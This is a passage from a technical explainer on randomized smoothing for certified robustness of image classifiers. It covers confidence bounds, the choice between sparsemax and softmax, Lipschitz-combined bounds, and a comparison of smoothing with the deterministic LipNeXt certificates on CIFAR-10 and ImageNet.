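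|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% at radius 1 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 19% at radius 2, 12% at radius 3 | 3.81 |

(The paper lists σ = 0.5 for the result at radius 2. That can't be right, since 100,000 unanimous votes certify only 1.91 at that noise level, so the result presumably belongs to σ = 1.)

An object in a higher-resolution image can remain just as recognisable at a larger σ, because averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the noise. For example, averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image produces a 56 × 56 image and reduces the noise in each pixel by a factor of 4.

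Better base networks have since raised these accuracies. Salman and colleagues trained a base network on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. For each training image, they searched for a small change that lowered the correct class's averaged softmax probability, then trained on noisy copies of the changed image. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably lower certified accuracies.

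In 2023, Carlini and colleagues placed a denoiser in front of a vision transformer, so the classifier received an input with less noise. Delattre and colleagues measured this model's certified accuracy on ImageNet as 69.6% at radius 0.5 and 51.6% at radius 1.

### Smoothing a network with a small constant

Smoothing doesn't require the base network to have a Lipschitz constant, but a small one helps. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, a smaller constant means the network's scores vary less under noise, so the same number of noisy copies of the input gives a more precise estimate of the average score.

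To benefit from this, the confidence bound must use the measured variance S. Delattre and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which allows an error of

√(2S log(2/α)/n) + 7 log(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

For 1-Lipschitz logits and σ = 0.25, the standard deviation of any class probability is at most 0.088. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, the error is then at most about 0.0052. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, gives a bound of 0.0195. If the measured average is 0.99, the smaller error raises the certified radius from 0.47 to 0.54. The program measures S directly, so it doesn't require the network's Lipschitz constant.

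The map from logits to scores also affects the variance. Voting, which gives the top class a score of 1, produces the largest margins but can amplify small fluctuations. If a class's score varies slightly around 1/2, its vote switches between 0 and 1, which gives the largest possible variance. Softmax keeps the variance lower but also shrinks the margins.

Sparsemax is an intermediate choice. It returns the probability vector closest to the logits in Euclidean distance, which gives low-scoring classes a probability of exactly zero. The logits (1, 0.5, −1) become (0.75, 0.25, 0) under sparsemax and about (0.57, 0.35, 0.08) under softmax.

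Delattre and colleagues prefer sparsemax partly because they assign both sparsemax and softmax a Lipschitz constant of 1. The constant of softmax is actually 1/2, so a fair comparison would use softmax at temperature 1/2, which raises its constant to 1. For two classes with logits 0.5 apart, softmax then gives a probability margin of 0.46, close to the 0.5 from sparsemax, whereas at temperature 1 it gives 0.24.

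Their procedure tries voting, softmax and sparsemax at 50 temperatures on a small sample. It keeps the combination with the largest certified radius, then draws a new sample for the certificate, so the choice doesn't bias the result. The procedure gave modest gains when applied to the model of Carlini and colleagues without retraining. The table shows the best result over σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 at each radius.

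| Dataset | Radius | Voting only | Chosen map and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 58.3% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | 0 | 79.9% | 80.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 25.5% | 27.4% |

A known constant can also tighten the smoothing bound itself. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of one score. Pair each noise vector e with its mirror image, in which only the component along v changes sign. The two noisy inputs are 2|v·e| apart, so their scores differ by at most 2L|v·e|, and never by more than 1. Putting both limits into Stein's lemma gives

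slope of the averaged score ≤ L (2Φ(1/(2Lσ)) − 1).

The combined limit is never larger than L, the limit from the network alone, or 1/(σ√(2π)), the limit from smoothing alone. The gain is greatest when these two are equal. The combined limit is then 21% lower than either, and a radius based on it is 26% larger.

(Delattre and colleagues note that 1/(σ√(2π)) is half the limit in an earlier lemma by Salman and colleagues, and they attribute the improvement to assuming a Lipschitz network. But the step-function argument gives the same limit without that assumption.)

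In the worked example, the Lipschitz constant of p_1 is at most 4.61/4 ≈ 1.15. Smoothing with σ = 0.35 gives about the same bound on its own, and combining the two bounds limits the slope of the averaged p_1 to 0.91.

Delattre and colleagues tested the combination on a small CIFAR-10 network of Sandwich layers with constant 5. At radius 0.25, the network's constant alone certified 27.2% of images, smoothing alone 28.2%, and the two together 39.1%. The combination helped this network, but the network itself was weak. At radius 0.14, the combination certified 52.6% of images, while *LipNeXt* reports 71.2% at nearly the same radius without sampling.

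### Comparison with deterministic certificates

Brau and colleagues argue that the computation smoothing requires and its probabilistic guarantee strongly limit its use. On ImageNet, though, smoothing is far more accurate at large radii. The table compares Delattre and colleagues' procedure with the largest *LipNeXt* model trained for radius 1.

| | Smoothing | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | At least 99.9% confidence for each image | Certain, apart from rounding and programming errors |
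| Base network | Any classifier | Only layers with a known constant |
| Work for each certificate | 10,000 noisy copies, about 7 seconds | One forward pass |
| Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 | 53.9% | 22.4% |

The smoothing result dates from 2023 and the LipNeXt result from 2026, so three years of progress on deterministic networks haven't closed the gap. The two models differ in architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the certification method. Smoothing's main advantage is that it can use a strong classifier not designed for certification.

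The results are closer on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.14, LipNeXt's best certified accuracy is 81.7%. The smoothed classifiers reach 88.5% at radius 0 and 76.2% at radius 0.25, so their accuracy at 0.14 is between those figures, and either method could be ahead. Smoothing leads at larger radii, with 60.2% at radius 0.5 compared with LipNeXt's best reported 54.9% at radius 0.42.

The difference in computing time matters most when a system must certify many predictions. At 7 seconds each, certifying a million ImageNet images would take about 81 days on a single processor of the type used in the test. In Delattre and colleagues' test on the Sandwich network, a deterministic certificate took 0.004 seconds and a smoothed one took 0.9 seconds, about 225 times as long.

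Increasing σ limits how sharply the probabilities can change with the input, much as raising the softmax temperature T does. With 1-Lipschitz logits, the slope of any class probability is at most √2/(4T), which equals the smoothing limit when T ≈ 0.89σ. Smoothing any network with σ = 0.25 therefore gives the same upper bound on the slope as using 1-Lipschitz logits at a temperature of 0.22. However, the smoothed classifier's probabilities also have sampling error, whereas the deterministic network's are exact up to rounding.
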